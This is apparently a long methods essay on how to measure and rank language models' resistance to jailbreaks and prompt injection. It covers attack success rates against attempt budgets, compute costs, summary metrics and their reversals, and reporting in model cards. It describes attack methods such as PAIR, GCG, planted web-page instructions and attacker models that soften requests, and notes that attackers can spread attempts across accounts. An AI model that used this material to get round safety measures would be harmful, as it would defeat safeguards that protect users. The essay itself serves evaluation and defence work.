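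Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted attack success rate (ASR) against computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), for ten models. Under an attack that uses fixed templates, Qwen3-4B looked safer than an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 by ASR after ten attempts (86% against 90%), but less safe by the computation needed to break half the requests (21.2 trillion operations against 25.7 trillion). The change of unit may not be the only reason the ranking reversed, since the two measures also compare the models at different points on the curve. The totals also include the computation used by an 8-billion-parameter judge, which makes small and large targets look closer in computation than they would be for an attacker who reads the answers without a judge model.

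Rankings can also reverse as the attacker uses more computation. Under PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3-4B was harder to break than a version with extra safety training when the attacker had little computation, but easier when the attacker had more.

A FLOP count leaves out work that someone has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak in a table. The lookup counts as zero FLOPs, however much work it took to discover the jailbreak.

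For closed models, outsiders can only estimate the FLOPs. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore count calls to the target model, which every attack without access to the weights has to make and which a tester can observe directly. They acknowledge that this leaves out tokens, prices and the human work of writing templates. It can also miss work done by the attacker's own model. With a limit of 20 calls to the target per request, an attack called TAP made about 50 calls to its attacking model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports the average number of tokens per query alongside its ASRs, which covers some of what the call count omits.

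Time is the hardest unit to standardise. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid it because hardware and software can change running time by orders of magnitude. But time may be what limits a person typing by hand. At one attempt a minute, 100 attempts take less than two hours and 10,000 take about a week without breaks.

### When the model has a budget too

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and operators can let them write more. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a January 2025 paper by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how this affects attacks on two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers separately varied the model's reasoning and the attacker's resources. Depending on the attack, these resources were the number of queries, the length of the prompt, or the number of malicious instructions on a web page.

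In the web page attack, the model had to answer a factual question from a page with planted instructions to output a certain word instead. Adding more of these instructions made the attack more likely to work, but with enough reasoning by the model, its success rate fell to zero in most settings.

More reasoning by the target model made little difference when another AI model rewrote harmful requests for up to 25 attempts, learning from each failure. This attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. The attacker could remove a request's obvious harmful intent, and answering it might then not break the target model's rules, even though the judge still counted the answer as a success.

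The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The average number of attempts they needed per successful attack roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, but varied little across the three middle levels (15.6 to 16.8).

Later tests on open models agree with both findings. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, while Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of harmful requests at every limit. They also found that more reasoning can make models less robust if they show their reasoning, since a longer text is more likely to contain something harmful. When they scored the reasoning itself, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to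 below 20% as the limit rose.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation during inference helps most when a model is already robust, so raising the reasoning level could widen the gap between two models. A ranking is therefore valid only for the reasoning levels used in the test. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest level but screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. They say higher levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, so the difference should have favoured Grok and Gemini, but those two still did worse.

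### Are thousands of attempts realistic?

One reason to count large budgets is that attackers can use software to send attempts day and night. Hughes and colleagues estimate that an attack with N = 100 on GPT-4o costs about $9. An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer has no accounts to close, and the attacker controls how the model runs.

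On a hosted model, 10,000 attempts are harder to make. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use quotas, rate limits and abuse detection, and may warn, restrict or suspend users who keep sending adversarial prompts, according to 2026 company documentation cited by He and colleagues. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reported in November 2026 that users may receive a warning or a temporary suspension for violations involving child sexual abuse material, and that repeated violations can lead to permanent removal.

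Such measures reduce N without changing p. If each refused request carries a 1% risk of losing the account, an account lasts about 100 attempts, so 10,000 attempts use up about 100 accounts. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues point out that a limit on attempts protects strong models much more than weak ones, because weak models break within the first few attempts.

Limits on attempts also don't stop attackers from practising on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised prompts on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed one. The prompts worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation hardly raised that figure, so practising on another model helped the attacker but didn't replace access to the target.

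When millions of people use the same model, even rare failures will happen. This is another argument for large budgets, and Beyer and colleagues give it as a reason to sample many responses. But it doesn't follow that ASR at large N should decide the ranking. If a million people each make one attempt, the expected number of harmful responses is a million times ASR@1. The artificial Models A and B have ASR@1 of 2% and 5%, so a million single attempts produce about 20,000 harmful responses from A and 50,000 from B, even though A's ASR is eight times B's after 100 attempts on each request.

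ASR at large N is the right measure when someone keeps trying the same request, or when many users try it and one success is enough because the person who gets the answer publishes it.

### Matching the budget to the attacker

A casual user has no special tools and limited patience. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) assumes that trying every known jailbreak on every request would take more resources than an average attacker realistically has. Even OpenAI's expert human testers needed 11 to 23 attempts per success. For casual users, ASR@1 and ASR@10 are the most relevant figures, and there is little reason to go beyond ASR@25.

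Money is the better unit because a funded attacker can buy access, accounts and expertise, but the total should include all three. The text attack of Hughes and colleagues cost between $321 and $3,428 per model at N = 10,000, which is a small sum for an organised group. Tests meant to cover such attackers should therefore run to at least 1,000 attempts, and preferably 10,000.

When an agent reads hostile web pages, the attacker writes a page once and the agent's owner pays for each visit. Suspending accounts does little to stop the attacker, who may not need one. The relevant budget is the number of times agents read the hostile text. ASR@1 multiplied by the number of visits gives the expected number of successful attacks, while ASR at 10 to 200 attempts suits an attacker who keeps rewriting a page to catch one particular target. Tests should run the agent at the reasoning level it will use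 in deployment, since reasoning strongly affects this kind of attack.

For an open-weight model, the attacker is limited by computation, and budgets of thousands of attempts are reasonable. Total FLOPs measure the computation an attack requires, while FLOPs divided by model size are better for comparing how well developers trained their models. Both measures apply only to attackers who don't modify the model. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and the effort this takes doesn't depend on how many prompts the original model would have resisted.

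## Which summary numbers keep the comparison stable?

A leaderboard usually shows one number per model, which means reducing each budget curve to a single figure. Models C and D, the two Beta-distributed models whose curves cross, are a good test of candidate summary numbers because their curves are known exactly. D is safer up to 16 attempts, and C is safer from 17 onward.

| Summary | Model C | Model D | Looks safer |
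|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@10 | 39.1% | 34.5% | D |
| ASR@100 | 67.7% | 84.0% | C |
| Average ASR, linear axis, up to N = 10 | 28.1% | 21.4% | D |
| Same, up to 100 | 56.5% | 65.6% | C |
| Same, up to 1,000 | 77.1% | 92.5% | C |
| Average ASR, logarithmic axis, up to N = 10 | 23.2% | 16.1% | D |
| Same, up to 100 | 38.8% | 38.7% | nearly tied |
| Same, up to 1,000 | 51.4% | 56.9% | C |
| Budget@20% | 3 | 5 | D |
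| Budget@50% | 22 | 19 | C |
| Budget@90% | about 5,100 | 171 | C |
| Slope at large N | 0.3 | 1.0 | C |
| Mean attempts to first success | infinite | infinite | neither |
| Same, capped at 10 | 7.6 | 8.2 | D |
| Same, capped at 100 | 44.2 | 35.3 | C |

Every summary in the table except the slope and the uncapped mean can rank either model first, depending on a setting the tester chooses. The slope always gives the same ranking, but only because it doesn't measure how high the curve is.

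### An average of the curve is a guess about attackers

ASR at a fixed budget is the simplest summary. It measures the risk from attackers who make exactly N attempts on each request, but doesn't show how that risk changes with more or fewer attempts. With 159 requests, its standard error is at most about 4 percentage points.

The area under the curve covers a range of N instead of a single value. Divided by the width of the range, it is the average height of the curve, which depends on the axis. On a linear axis every value of N counts equally, so in an average up to 1,000, nine tenths of the weight is on budgets above 100. On a logarithmic axis every tenfold increase counts equally, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 get a third each. The linear average switches from D to C once the range reaches 34 attempts, while the logarithmic average switches just past 100.

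All of these summaries have the same form,

A = w₁·ASR@1 + w₂·ASR@2 + … + w_B·ASR@B,

where the weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, and B is the largest budget. (The logarithmic area in the table treats N as continuous, which replaces the sum with an integral and changes nothing else.) ASR@10 puts all the weight on N = 10.

Let Δ(N) be one model's ASR@N minus the other's. The difference between their weighted averages is then the sum of w_N·Δ(N). If the first model's curve is never above the second's, no Δ(N) is positive, so the sum can't be positive and every weighted average gives the same order, apart from ties. If the curves cross, Δ is positive at some budget j and negative at some budget k, so moving all the weight from j to k reverses the order.

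For C and D, Δ is +4.6 points at N = 10 and −16.3 points at N = 100. A weighted average of only these two budgets gives a tie when N = 10 has 78% of the weight. D looks safer if N = 10 has more weight than that, and C looks safer if it has less. Any average that includes both budgets will depend on the weights in this way, because the two models' curves cross between N = 10 and N = 100.

The weight w_N can be read as the share of attackers who give up after N attempts, which makes A the success rate of an attacker picked at random. A linear average up to 1,000 then assumes that half of all attackers make more than 500 attempts on every request, which seems implausible for any real population. A logarithmic average assumes that as many attackers stop between 1 and 10 attempts as between 100 and 1,000, which is more plausible but still a guess.

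Scores that give more points for earlier success are also weighted averages of the budget curve. Suppose a first success on attempt t earns g(t) points, where g starts at 1 and falls as t grows. The average score then gives the curve's value at budget N a weight of w_N = g(N) − g(N + 1) for every N below B, and its value at B a weight of w_B = g(B).

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score of this type, arguing that each extra call to the model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. In their experiments, a success loses at most 0.2 points for being late, so at least 80% of the weight stays on ASR at the full budget. Such a score is therefore unlikely to change rankings often, and it didn't change the ranking of three open models. Under GCG, Vicuna had an ASR of 54% and a score of 45.3%, Zephyr 53% and 45.1%, and Mistral 46% and 39.0%. Under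 PAIR, each model's score was exactly 0.8 times its ASR, as it would be if every success had taken the largest possible penalty, so the order stayed the same.

### Budget@τ reads the same curve sideways

Budget@τ is the number of attempts needed to reach a given level of risk. Feng and colleagues propose it as a safety metric because people ask how many attempts it takes to break, for example, 90% of the requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues base their computation-to-50% measure on a similar idea from older work on computer security, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

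Budget@τ is the number of attempts needed to reach an attack success rate of τ. Crossings between ASR@N curves affect it in the same way as they affect a weighted average of ASR@N. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model needs at least as many attempts to reach any τ. If the curves cross, the models' order depends on whether τ is above or below the success rate at which they cross. The curves for C and D cross between 46% and 47%, so Budget@20% and Budget@50% put the two models in opposite orders.

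Sampling error is a bigger problem for these budgets than for ASR because, where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in ASR causes a very large error in the number of attempts. With 159 requests, a measured ASR of 90% has a standard error of 2.4 points. Model C reaches 87.6% after about 2,500 attempts and 92.4% after about 12,700, so its estimated Budget@90% of 5,100 could easily be half or double the true value. For D, the same error gives a range of only 134 to 231. At 50%, the ranges are 16 to 29 for C and 16 to 22 for D, which overlap so much that the order of the two estimates means little.

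The attack may also never reach the chosen level. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' ten-step GCG attack, one version of Tulu 3 had an ASR of 31% and Qwen3-4B had 36%. Neither reached 50%, so the budget needed to reach that level counts as infinite for both models and can't be used to compare them.

A tester can try to forecast the missing value. Feng and colleagues derive

N_τ ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

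from n attempts per request and the fitted Beta parameter α. In three cases, with τ = 95% and n = 200, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, when the measured figures were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of 4% to 19% are respectable, but these forecasts extended the data by a factor of two and a half at most. The exponent 1/α makes longer forecasts fragile when α is small. From C's ASR@100, the forecast for 90% is about 5,000 attempts if the fitted α is 0.30, 10,900 if it is 0.25 and 2,800 if it is 0.35.

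### A slope without a height

The slope b in Hughes and colleagues' formula measures how quickly the remaining resistance falls as attempts increase. It is useful for forecasting but makes a poor safety score. If a developer halved p on every request, attackers would need about twice as many attempts to reach any given ASR, but the slope at large N would stay the same.

Among the six commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o have the same slope (0.37) even though their ASRs at N = 50 are 16 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly flatter line than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Sonnet would rank as safer by slope, although Flash has the lower ASR at all seven published budgets. This is a worse failure than any reversal in the table above, because the two measured curves don't cross and Flash ranks as safer by every average of them.

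The slope also depends on the range of N over which the tester measures it. A straight line between the points at N = 1 and N = 10 has a similar slope for both models, 0.39 for C and 0.45 for D. Between 100 and 1,000, the slopes are 0.34 and 0.97. D's slope of 0.97 depends on very few requests. On a test set of 159 requests, D would have about three left unbroken after 1,000 attempts. With two left the slope would be 1.14, and with four it would be 0.83.

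### Why the mean number of attempts can be infinite

The average number of attempts needed to break a request seems like the most natural measure of effort. If T is the attempt on which a request first breaks, the mean of T is the sum, over N = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the request is still unbroken after N attempts. For a whole test set, that probability is the share of requests still unbroken, 1 − ASR@N.

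For Model D the unbroken share is 19/(19 + N), so the mean is

19/19 + 19/20 + 19/21 + …

This is 19 times the tail of the harmonic series, which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite even though half of D's requests break within 19 attempts.

The mean number of attempts is also infinite for any Beta distribution with α ≤ 1. A request with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1). The integrand for the mean is therefore proportional to p^(α−2) near zero, and its integral is finite only if α > 1. In that case the mean is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1).

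Ten of Feng and colleagues' 12 fitted distributions have α below 1, so under those fits the mean doesn't exist. One of the two exceptions is almost as awkward. For ADV-LLM against Llama 3.1 8B with a language-model judge, α is 1.01 and β is 0.77. A single attempt then succeeds 57% of the time, but the mean is about 78 attempts, and lowering α by 0.01 would make it infinite. (This fit also failed the paper's statistical checks.)

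On a real test set, the mean number of rounds to the first success is finite if every request can be broken, but the few hardest requests largely determine it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an attack that eventually broke every request on all 40 models tested. The median was below ten rounds for 31 of the models, while the mean was far above the median for nearly all of them. The hardest request took from 6 to 926 rounds to break, depending on the model.

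The median avoids this problem, but it is the same as Budget@50%. Leaving out the unbroken requests does not solve it. Suppose one model always blocks 90% of requests and has p = 50% on the rest, while another has p = 2% on everything. The average over successes is two attempts for the first model and 50 for the second, so the first looks far weaker, even though a patient attacker breaks only 10% of its requests and all of the second model's.

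A better remedy is to cap the number of attempts. The tester picks a limit B, counts every request still unbroken after B attempts as B, and averages the counts across all requests. This capped mean is always finite, and with 159 requests its standard error can't exceed about 4% of B. He et al. report it with B = 100 as "average target calls".

It is easy to calculate from recorded attempts. If a request has c successes in n attempts, and n is also the cap, its capped mean is

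(n + 1)/(c + 1) if c is at least 1, and n if c is 0.

A request with one success in ten attempts therefore counts as 5.5, one with five successes as 1.8, and one with none as 10. This formula, like the estimator for ASR@N, holds only if the tester continues making attempts after the first success.

The capped mean is again an area. Because the unbroken share is 1 − ASR@N, the capped mean equals B minus the sum of ASR@N from N = 1 to B − 1. It therefore ranks any two models exactly as the linear average up to B − 1 does, and its ranking depends on the range in the same way. C and D change places when the cap goes from 34 to 35, about twice the number of attempts at which their curves cross, because C needs the extra attempts to make up for its weak start.

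*TRACE* (2026) uses another finite measure, the cost per successful jailbreak, which divides the average effort per request by the ASR. If the attacker gives up on a request after one attempt, C takes 10 attempts per success and D takes 20. If the attacker gives up after 100, C takes 65 and D takes 42. Both figures rise with the limit because the extra attempts go to the requests that are hardest to break, so a figure of this kind means very little unless the limit is reported with it.

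### Crossing curves in medicine and image recognition

Medical statisticians have long dealt with crossing curves. Their survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each time after treatment. The unbroken share is the same kind of curve, with requests in place of patients, attempts in place of time, and the first successful attack in place of death. Requests that never break during a test correspond to patients still alive when the trial ends.

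Trials usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying at a given moment among the patients still alive in each group. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, point out that this practice implicitly assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays constant over time, and that this assumption has failed in some trials. It also fails for C and D. C's risk is twice D's on the first attempt, lower than D's from the sixth attempt on, and only 0.3 times D's after many attempts. A single ratio for the whole period would blend these values and wouldn't accurately describe the early or late attempts.

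Testing whether two survival curves differ has the same difficulty as summarising them. Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, warn that the standard log-rank test can become poor at detecting a difference when hazards aren't proportional. An early advantage and a later disadvantage can partly cancel out.

Royston and Parmar suggest using the restricted mean survival time, the average time lived up to a chosen horizon. It is the medical version of the capped mean and became popular for much the same reasons. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* notes that the survival rate at one fixed time doesn't summarise the whole course of a disease, and that the ordinary mean may be impossible to estimate when some patients outlive the study.

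The ranking can still reverse with the restricted mean, though. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* states that the difference between two groups can change sign if their curves cross before the horizon. The horizon should therefore be fixed in advance, as in the definition in *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs*. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the usual normal approximation still works when the analyst takes the horizon from the data. That keeps the error estimate sound, but a tester could still look for the horizon at which a favoured model wins.

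*Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* (Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen, 2022) compares restricted means as curves, over many horizons instead of one. Doing the same for C and D would show that which model ranks higher depends on the cap. D is ahead by 0.6 attempts at a cap of 10, the two are level at around 34, and C is ahead by 9 attempts at 100 and by 154 at 1,000.

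The standard formulas for comparing two groups in a trial assume that the groups contain different patients. Two models face the same requests, so a paired bootstrap over requests would use information that these formulas leave out. A tester can also attempt the same request a thousand times, which gives a much better estimate of its p than a single death gives of a patient's risk.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually plot a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, measured by how much the attacker may alter the image. Biggio and Roli's 2018 review *Wild Patterns* calls this plot a security evaluation curve, and a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommends it. The curves of different classifiers are known to cross, since a classifier trained on altered images is often less accurate than an ordinary one without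 an attack but more accurate under a strong one. Ehghaghi and colleagues' plots of ASR against computation follow this practice.

### How often do the summaries disagree on real models?

No study seems to have ranked a large set of models by each of these summaries and checked how far the rankings hold as the budget changes. In the closest published test, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared model rankings on two sets of requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and found rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 for ASR@10 and 0.98 to 1.00 for computation to 50%. Some requests appear in both sets. Each measure is thus repeatable on new requests, but the two measures could still rank models differently from each other.

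Published results allow a rough check of how often ASR@100 and the capped mean rank models in the same order. He et al. attacked five models with eight methods and reported both numbers for each combination. Their aim was to compare attacks, but their HarmBench results also provide 80 comparisons between two models under the same attack. The two summaries give the same order in 72 comparisons and opposite orders in six. In the other two, the models tie on ASR@100. In all six disagreements, the models are within three points of each other on ASR@100.

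Under random text variation, ASR@100 and the average number of attempts rank two Llama 3.1 models differently. The 8B model has a higher ASR@100 than the 70B model (96% against 93%), but it also takes more attempts on average to break (27.4 against 23.0). This couldn't happen if the 8B model's curve were at or above the 70B model's throughout, so the measured curves must cross somewhere before 100 attempts. Neither number shows where. JailbreakBench gives the same pattern, with 95% against 88% and 32.8 attempts against 29.6. Finding it on both test sets is encouraging, but the gaps at 100 attempts are only six requests out of 200 and seven out of 100. They would be statistically significant only if nearly all the requests where the two models' results differed went the same way.

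Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked nine models directly with three attacks on HarmBench, which gives another 108 pairwise comparisons. ASR@10 and computation to 50% rank the two models the same way in 98 of them and in opposite ways in seven. In the other three, the models tie on one of the measures. Some of the seven disagreements may come more from measuring computation instead of attempts than from using a different summary number.

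However, summaries can agree on which model is safer even when the models' curves cross. Under PAIR, the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B does better than the ordinary version on ASR@10 (75% against 98%), on computation to 50%, and on average efficiency, the paper's area-based measure. The two curves still cross, and none of the three summaries shows this.

The results for the six commercial models tested by Hughes and colleagues fit the weighting argument. For the 14 pairs that keep their order, any average of the seven published figures gives the same order. For the remaining pair, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, the logarithmic average from N = 50 to 1,000 is about 0.9 points lower for GPT-4o-mini. Extending the range to 10,000 puts Opus ahead by about 0.1 points, a negligible difference.

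On the available evidence, the choice of summary number matters most for models with similar results, which are the ones people are most likely to want ranked. It seldom matters for models that are far apart.

### Rank only where the curves keep their order

The safest rule is for a tester to state a range of budgets and call one model safer than another only if its curve is lower throughout that range. Any average over the range then gives the same ranking, whatever the weights, and so does Budget@τ at any level both curves reach. If the curves cross inside the range, the tester leaves the pair unranked and reports where they cross.

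The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked relative to each other. Among the commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks first on the measured curves between 50 and 10,000 attempts, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini share last place because their curves cross between 250 and 500 attempts. If the range were 50 to 250 attempts, GPT-4o-mini would rank above Opus and the order would be complete.

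Because of sampling error, a comparison can also be inconclusive. If the confidence band for the difference between two curves includes zero over much of the range, the tester may have shown neither an order nor a crossing. Such cases are probably common. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) used this kind of band to compare nine publicly available reasoning models with the models they were trained from, measuring correct answers instead of jailbreaks. Only one of the nine pairs showed a real crossing, by a narrow margin, and none did after correction for the number of pairs tested.

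The same band gives a range for the crossing point, from where the band first touches zero to where it is wholly on the other side. For one small model tested on 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found that the trained version was ahead for certain up to 10 attempts and behind for certain from 61, so it first fell behind somewhere between 11 and 61. Even this wide range required 128 attempts on each problem with each model.

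A crossing point also depends on the test settings. Yang compared the same two models on an earlier set of 1,000 problems and found no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000. The results differed because the shorter limits cut off the untrained model's answers more often.

Testers have to choose the range of attempts before they see the results. Otherwise, they can choose a range that ends just before an inconvenient crossing of the curves, or a cap just beyond it. Ulurmak and Kurban call for safety results at attempt budgets fixed in advance, which would prevent this. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published rankings couldn't yet support even a partial order.

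Readers who still need a single answer, such as buyers choosing between two models whose curves cross, will find the crossing point more useful than an average. If C and D were products, a buyer who expected attackers to stop after five or ten attempts should choose D, and one who expected hundreds of attempts should choose C.

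## What should leaderboards and model cards report?

A buyer can find where two budget curves cross only if testers publish results for more than one number of attempts. Some AI developers now do this in their system cards (also called model cards), the safety reports they release with new models. But they count attempts in different ways, even within a single card.

### What developers publish now

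OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four kinds of robustness test. The table compares them with the prompt injection tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same week, and with HarmBench.

| Test | Attack | Attempts | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stored jailbreaks | Prompts that attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models | One per prompt | One refusal rate per risk area, with 95% intervals |
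| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Conversations that adapt to the model's answers | A range of budgets | Curve |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | Automated attacker | Average per query | One rate |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks from public competitions | 1, 10 and 15 | Three rates |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | Three rates |
| Anthropic, coding and computer use | Trained attacker, 40 and 14 scenarios | 200 | Rate per attempt and number of scenarios broken |
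| Anthropic, browser | Attacks that worked on an older model, 110 environments | 10 | Rate per attempt and number of environments broken |
| HarmBench | 510 requests, many attack methods | One greedy response per prompt | One rate |

OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closest to a full budget curve. The model passes at a budget of N attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the curve plots 1 − ASR@N and falls as N grows. OpenAI's prompt injection result, by contrast, is a single-attempt rate. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

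The Gray Swan benchmark is nearly a common measure, since both companies report results for the same three attempt budgets on attack sets of almost the same size. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on a version of Astra with safeguards on, but ran the jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the two sets of results describe different systems. The shading in OpenAI's chart marks the number of attempts, but readers could mistake it for error bars.

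An older Gray Swan benchmark covered one to 100 attempts in 19 scenarios, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. The newer benchmark has almost twice as many scenarios but stops at 15 attempts, so it gives less information about persistent attackers.

Both companies have since published newer cards. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection but none on stored jailbreaks. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

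The cards give less detail about judges. OpenAI says its multi-turn scores depend on whether a response could meaningfully help with a harmful request, but it doesn't give the judge's error rate alongside the curve. In its earlier card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI attributed some of one model's apparent failures to grader errors.

For that GPT-5.2 test, OpenAI also dropped every request that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This filter helps a single-attempt test separate models, but it can remove the requests that rarely produce unsafe responses, and those requests determine the ranking after thousands of attempts. If a request has a 1% chance per attempt of producing an unsafe response on each of five models, all five will respond safely to a single attempt about 95% of the time.

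### Where the published recommendations differ

Beyer and colleagues want researchers to separate single-attempt from many-attempt results and to compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ask for equal numbers of responses, plus a baseline in which the tester repeats the unmodified request just as often. If an attack gets five responses per request, the unmodified request should get five too. This baseline shows how much of the attack's success comes from repetition alone. Ulurmak and Kurban ask testers to fix the attempt budgets in advance and to follow the same locked versions of models over time.

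Comparing models at the same number of attack attempts is more practical than comparing them at the same attack success rate, since some models never reach the chosen rate. A published curve of success rate against number of attempts lets readers make either comparison.

The recommendations differ more on judges. Beyer and colleagues suggest reporting results from several popular judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. When they compared two judges on 5.3 million responses, they found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% between models. Using two judges would reveal a disagreement, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it wouldn't show which judge was wrong. They want testers to compare the judge with independent human labels, and to validate the whole procedure, including the step that counts a request as broken if the judge counts any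 response as a successful attack. They also want the final judge to be separate from the one that guided the attack.

Checking 100 responses can reveal that a judge fails badly on a new defence, but the sample is too small to validate results at large N. If the judge flags none of 100 harmless responses, its true false-positive rate could still be 3%. At that rate, if errors are independent, false positives alone would mark 95% of requests as broken within 100 attempts.

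Beyer and colleagues also put more weight on the size of the test set. Common safety sets contain only 100 to 500 requests. The paper names AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, as a step towards larger ones. Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that headline claims use the full set. They would report refusals of harmless requests alongside ASR, because a model can lower its ASR at every budget by refusing nearly everything.

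Nguyen and colleagues oppose combining everything into one safety score, as do Ulurmak and Kurban. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of repeated requests and reporting severity, cost and sensitivity to settings separately.

### Seven items for a minimum report

Together, these recommendations make a long list, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that all the records they ask for are available even for their own study. A shorter list would be enough to show whether two models change places in the ranking, provided the tester also names the attack, the judge, the model version and its settings, including any system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its model's handling of harmful requests, so results for the chatbot and for the model without that prompt can differ.

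Leaderboards and model cards should report attack success rate (ASR) at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and at a stated maximum. Attacks with more attempts succeed on harder requests, so these figures show at what level of difficulty two models differ. Stating the maximum reminds readers that ASR may keep rising beyond it.

**Intervals from resampling requests.** The report should include an interval for each model and one for the gap between two models, the latter from a paired bootstrap. If the attack involves random choices, such as a search with a random starting point, the tester should also repeat the complete run because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, 100 responses within one run are still only one trial of the whole procedure.

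Leaderboards and model cards should include a table of how many requests had zero successful attacks, one, two and so on. The table takes little space, and readers can use it to calculate the attack success rate for any number of attempts up to the number recorded.

Without these counts, a percentage can be hard to interpret. In a summary of the Fable 5 system card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives coding attacks a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with the note "200 attempts/scenario" underneath. If the test had 40 scenarios, like the later one for Fable 5.1, these must be shares of attempts, because one broken scenario out of 40 would already be 2.5%. That would mean 33 successful attacks on Fable 5 and 167 on Opus 4.8, out of 8,000 attempts each. The 33 could all be in one scenario or spread over 33, and the 167 could be in anywhere from one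 to all 40, so the percentages don't show which model had more broken scenarios after 200 attempts.

Leaderboards and model cards should report the share of requests that were never broken. This share can be calculated from the counts, but it deserves its own line because these requests determine what happens when attackers make more attempts than the test did.

**Judge error at the largest budget.** *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. Their false positives also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. Testers can check for these by reading the flagged responses to each request counted as broken until they find one that is harmful. If none is, the request counts as unbroken. With 200 requests, this may take only a few hundred readings, however many attempts the testers made. Testers should also read a random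 sample of unflagged responses to look for harm the judge missed.

**Distinctness of attempts.** The ratio of distinct responses to attempts takes seconds to calculate and can expose copied attempts.

Leaderboards and model cards should show the cost of an attack by listing calls to the target model, the attacking model and the judge separately, including failed calls and retries. Readers can then leave out the judge if the attacker they are concerned about wouldn't need one, or recalculate the total when prices change.

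### A filled-in example

The numbers below are invented. A tester makes 1,000 attempts on each of 200 requests against two models, J and K, using the same random text variations and the same judge.

| Item | Model J | Model K | Gap (K minus J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 2.2% (1.8 to 2.5) | 6.8% (4.8 to 8.7) | +4.6 (+2.7 to +6.6) |
| ASR@10 | 17.2% (14.8 to 19.6) | 21.4% (16.4 to 26.3) | +4.2 (−1.3 to +9.7) |
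| ASR@100 | 66.4% (62.0 to 70.7) | 33.7% (27.7 to 39.8) | −32.6 (−40.1 to −25.2) |
| ASR@1,000 (maximum) | 90.0% (85.8 to 94.2) | 50.0% (43.1 to 56.9) | −40.0 (−48.1 to −31.9) |
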